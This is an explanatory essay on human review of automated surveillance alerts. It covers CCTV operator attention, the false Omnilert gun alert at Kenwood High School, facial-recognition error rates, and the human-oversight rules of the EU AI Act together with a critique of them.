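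The full version of *The Human Ceiling* reports that a measurable decline in attention begins within 15 to 30 minutes. It also reports an older experiment in which people detected about 84% of staged events on nine monitors and 64% on sixteen. Attention declines quite early, but people don't stop seeing events at 20 minutes.

A pointer on a dial is also a poor model of a control room, where operators choose which camera to study and may know where trouble usually starts. *Human Factors of CCTV*, a 2012 literature review, found many opinions about how many screens and pictures one person should have, but no hard evidence. It does cite some field experiments on road and rail cameras, after which the researchers recommended showing at most nine pictures at once if there is a lot of movement and 16 if there is little. For detecting targets reliably, they suggested one active monitor, with the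 others blank until an alarm switches them on.

The number of cameras operators watch can matter more than how long they watch. The review describes a control room in which three people, or two at night, were responsible for 1,100 camera views. When they saw an incident, they called the police and turned straight to other cameras, because they couldn't leave the rest unattended until the police arrived.

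Alarms are a sensible answer to this problem because guards no longer have to watch everything. But a guard who gets 100 alarms a day, fewer than two of them for real events, still has to stay alert for something rare. Removing false alarms helps her more than requiring a break every 20 minutes, although she could have both.

### The false gun alert at Kenwood High School

On 20 October 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen was waiting with friends outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, after football practice. He had a bag of crisps. Omnilert, an AI system that searches the school district's camera pictures for guns, raised an alert. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives this timeline:

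- **7:04 p.m.** Omnilert sent the alert for review.
- **7:05 to 7:06 p.m.** Three people reviewed and cancelled it: the district's executive director of school safety, a school safety manager, and a Maryland Safe Schools facilitator with the county police.
- **7:17 p.m.** The school's principal reported the alert to the police officer assigned to the school. It was after school hours, so he called the local precinct.
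- **7:23 p.m.** The first officer arrived, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon.

Officers pointed guns at Allen and handcuffed him. He had no weapon.

The principal did not know the alert had been cancelled. According to The Baltimore Banner's *IG says no bias found after AI tool said student had a gun*, Maryland's inspector general for education found that 15 people had received the alert, five from the school system and ten from the police. The principal opened it from a text message and enlarged the picture on a phone. The inspector general noted that someone doing this could miss the second text, which cancelled the alert. The principal noticed that text only after the police had cleared the school grounds.

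So the official review worked, and took about two minutes. The principal wasn't part of it, since the district says it sends alerts to principals only for their awareness. But an earlier check by Omnilert's own staff had failed. A spokesperson told CBS News that the staff "verified and forwarded" the picture within seconds (*Baltimore County students sue over AI system*).

Four students sued the district, the police and Omnilert in November 2026. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun*, they allege in their complaint that the principal sent a screenshot of Allen to the school's police officer more than ten minutes after the cancellation. Their lawyer says the principal overrode the cancellation, which would mean she knew of it. The inspector general's account contradicts this. No court has yet ruled on the claims.

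The inspector general recommended reviewing how many people receive alerts, having staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages, and training them twice a year. Training helps only if people remember it under pressure, so it would be safer to make the old alert impossible to misread. If the link in the first text had opened a picture with "CANCELLED" across it, the principal would have seen the current status even if she started there. The precinct could also be required to call the safety office before sending armed officers, which would have exposed the mistake. WMAR-2 News' *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color* reports the inspector general's warning that the school system loses control over alerts once the police are involved. Cancelling an alert in the software isn't enough, because somebody may already have passed it on by telephone.

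The case also illustrates the base-rate problem. According to the complaint, the alert carried a confidence rating of 90%, yet the inspector general found that fewer than 1% of the thousands of alerts since 2023 had required the police. A principal who reads "90%" could easily take it as the chance that a student has a gun. The New Republic's *Cops Detained Teens at Gunpoint After AI Misidentified Bag of Chips* reports the inspector general's figure as 99% false positives, but some of those alerts may have correctly detected guns that needed no response, such as a police officer's.

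The students' lawyer told WMAR-2 News that the county has 12 false alerts a day (*Students sue Baltimore County schools, police*). If he is right, each of the district's 9,500 cameras raises a false alert only about once every two years on average. Even with so few errors per camera, almost all of a detector's alarms can be false.

### When nobody answers in time

Delay can do more harm than a false alarm. A well-documented example, which involved no AI, is the Manchester Arena bombing of May 2017. A member of the public told a steward that he was worried about a man with a large backpack. The steward had no radio, and the colleague he eventually told couldn't get through to the control room. The man with the backpack had also spent time in a spot that the cameras didn't cover. About a quarter of an hour after the first warning, he set off a bomb that killed 22 people. The chairman of the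 public inquiry concluded in 2021 that fewer people would very probably have died if security staff had stepped in.

An unanswered alarm should therefore go to a second reviewer, like a refund case that nobody accepts, but after perhaps 30 seconds instead of a few minutes. The police could also start driving towards the school during the review, provided that the message is marked "unconfirmed" and nobody draws a gun because of it. At Kenwood, waiting for the review would have delayed the police by about two minutes. With a real gunman, people could die because of that delay, which is the best argument for sending the police early. They should still be told the result of the review once there is one.

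### Identifying the person on camera

Facial recognition compares a face on camera with stored photographs. In 2019, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 algorithms and found that, for many of them, false matches were 10 to 100 times as common in some groups of people as in others. Newer algorithms make fewer errors, but a site has to check the one it uses.

Suppose a shopping centre uses software to compare its visitors with photographs of banned shoplifters. The software falsely matches one in 100,000 visitors from one group and one in 10,000 from another, and 20,000 people from each group visit every week. If guards act on every match, they will stop an innocent person from the first group about once every five weeks and one from the second about twice a week. The centre should therefore not exclude anyone because of a match alone, and it should count wrongful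 stops separately for each group.

The reviewer might not correct the imbalance. In 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, for a theft he hadn't committed, after facial recognition software suggested him as a match for a blurry store video. A security contractor then picked him out of a set of photographs, but she had only seen the same video, so her choice added very little evidence even though it looked like independent confirmation. Under a 2024 settlement, Detroit police may no longer arrest anyone based on a facial recognition match alone, or on a photo line-up that directly follows one.

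Omnilert looks for objects and doesn't identify anybody. The inspector general found no bias in the Kenwood alert, and noted that the software doesn't consider race or gender. But software can make more errors with some groups than others without using race as an input. For example, an object may stand out less against some skin tones in poor light. The district would have to count false alerts by group to find out whether error rates differ. Allen's grandfather also asked whether the principal would have reported white students, which can't be determined by testing the software.

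Privacy should also affect who gets to decide. Filtering can protect privacy, since the guard in the earlier example sees about 100 clips a day instead of 2,000. But the agents still analyse everyone, and a guard could ask a vision-language model where the woman in the red coat went after lunch. Permission to judge alarms shouldn't include permission to follow a person from camera to camera. That search should require a stated reason and a second person's approval.

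### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act spells out the duty to design high-risk systems for effective human oversight. These systems include many uses of biometric identification. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
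- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- stop the system safely.

Another article requires the organisation that uses the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

A stricter rule applies to remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. The organisation may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule doesn't cover systems that only confirm that somebody is who they claim to be, such as a face scan that opens an office door. EU or national law can also waive it for policing, migration, border control and asylum where lawmakers consider it disproportionate. This is a significant exception because a mistake by the police or a border agency can deprive somebody of their freedom.

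The Act separately bans the police from using live facial recognition in public places, except for a few purposes such as finding an abducted child. Even then, the police normally need advance permission from a court or an independent authority.

The duties in Article 14 were due to apply to biometrics and other listed uses from August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that an amendment has moved the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. Many of these rules might not apply to a system like Omnilert, even in Europe. It doesn't identify anyone, so the two-person rule wouldn't apply, and object detection may not fall under any of the high-risk uses.

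Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, argued in 2022 that rules of this kind can do harm. He reviewed 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people mostly can't do what the policies expect. The promise of a human check then makes a faulty system look acceptable and shifts blame from the agency and the vendor to the employee who approved the output. Green proposes that an agency first justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that its form of oversight works. The public would then have a say before the agency adopts the algorithm.

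This objection applies to the two-person rule, because two tired guards can each look at the software's match and press "confirm". The preamble to the Act says that it may be enough for the system's logs to record both checks, and that one of the two people may be the system's operator. Those logs would show that two people had responded, but not that either had compared the faces carefully.

Defenders can reply that a guard without the legal right to override a match is worse off than one with it, and that a company with no duty to provide human oversight might drop its reviewers altogether. Human review also sometimes works, as when the three officials cancelled the Kenwood alert. And Article 14 requires effective oversight, so a regulator could reasonably ask for proof.

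That last reply is the strongest, but only if regulators ask. They could require a company to test its reviewers with planted false matches and report how many each reviewer rejects without seeing the other's answer. If two reviewers together reject hardly more than one does alone, the company should change how they work or stop acting on the matches. This would meet much of Green's objection to the review itself, but it would not address his view that the public should first decide whether the cameras should identify people at all.
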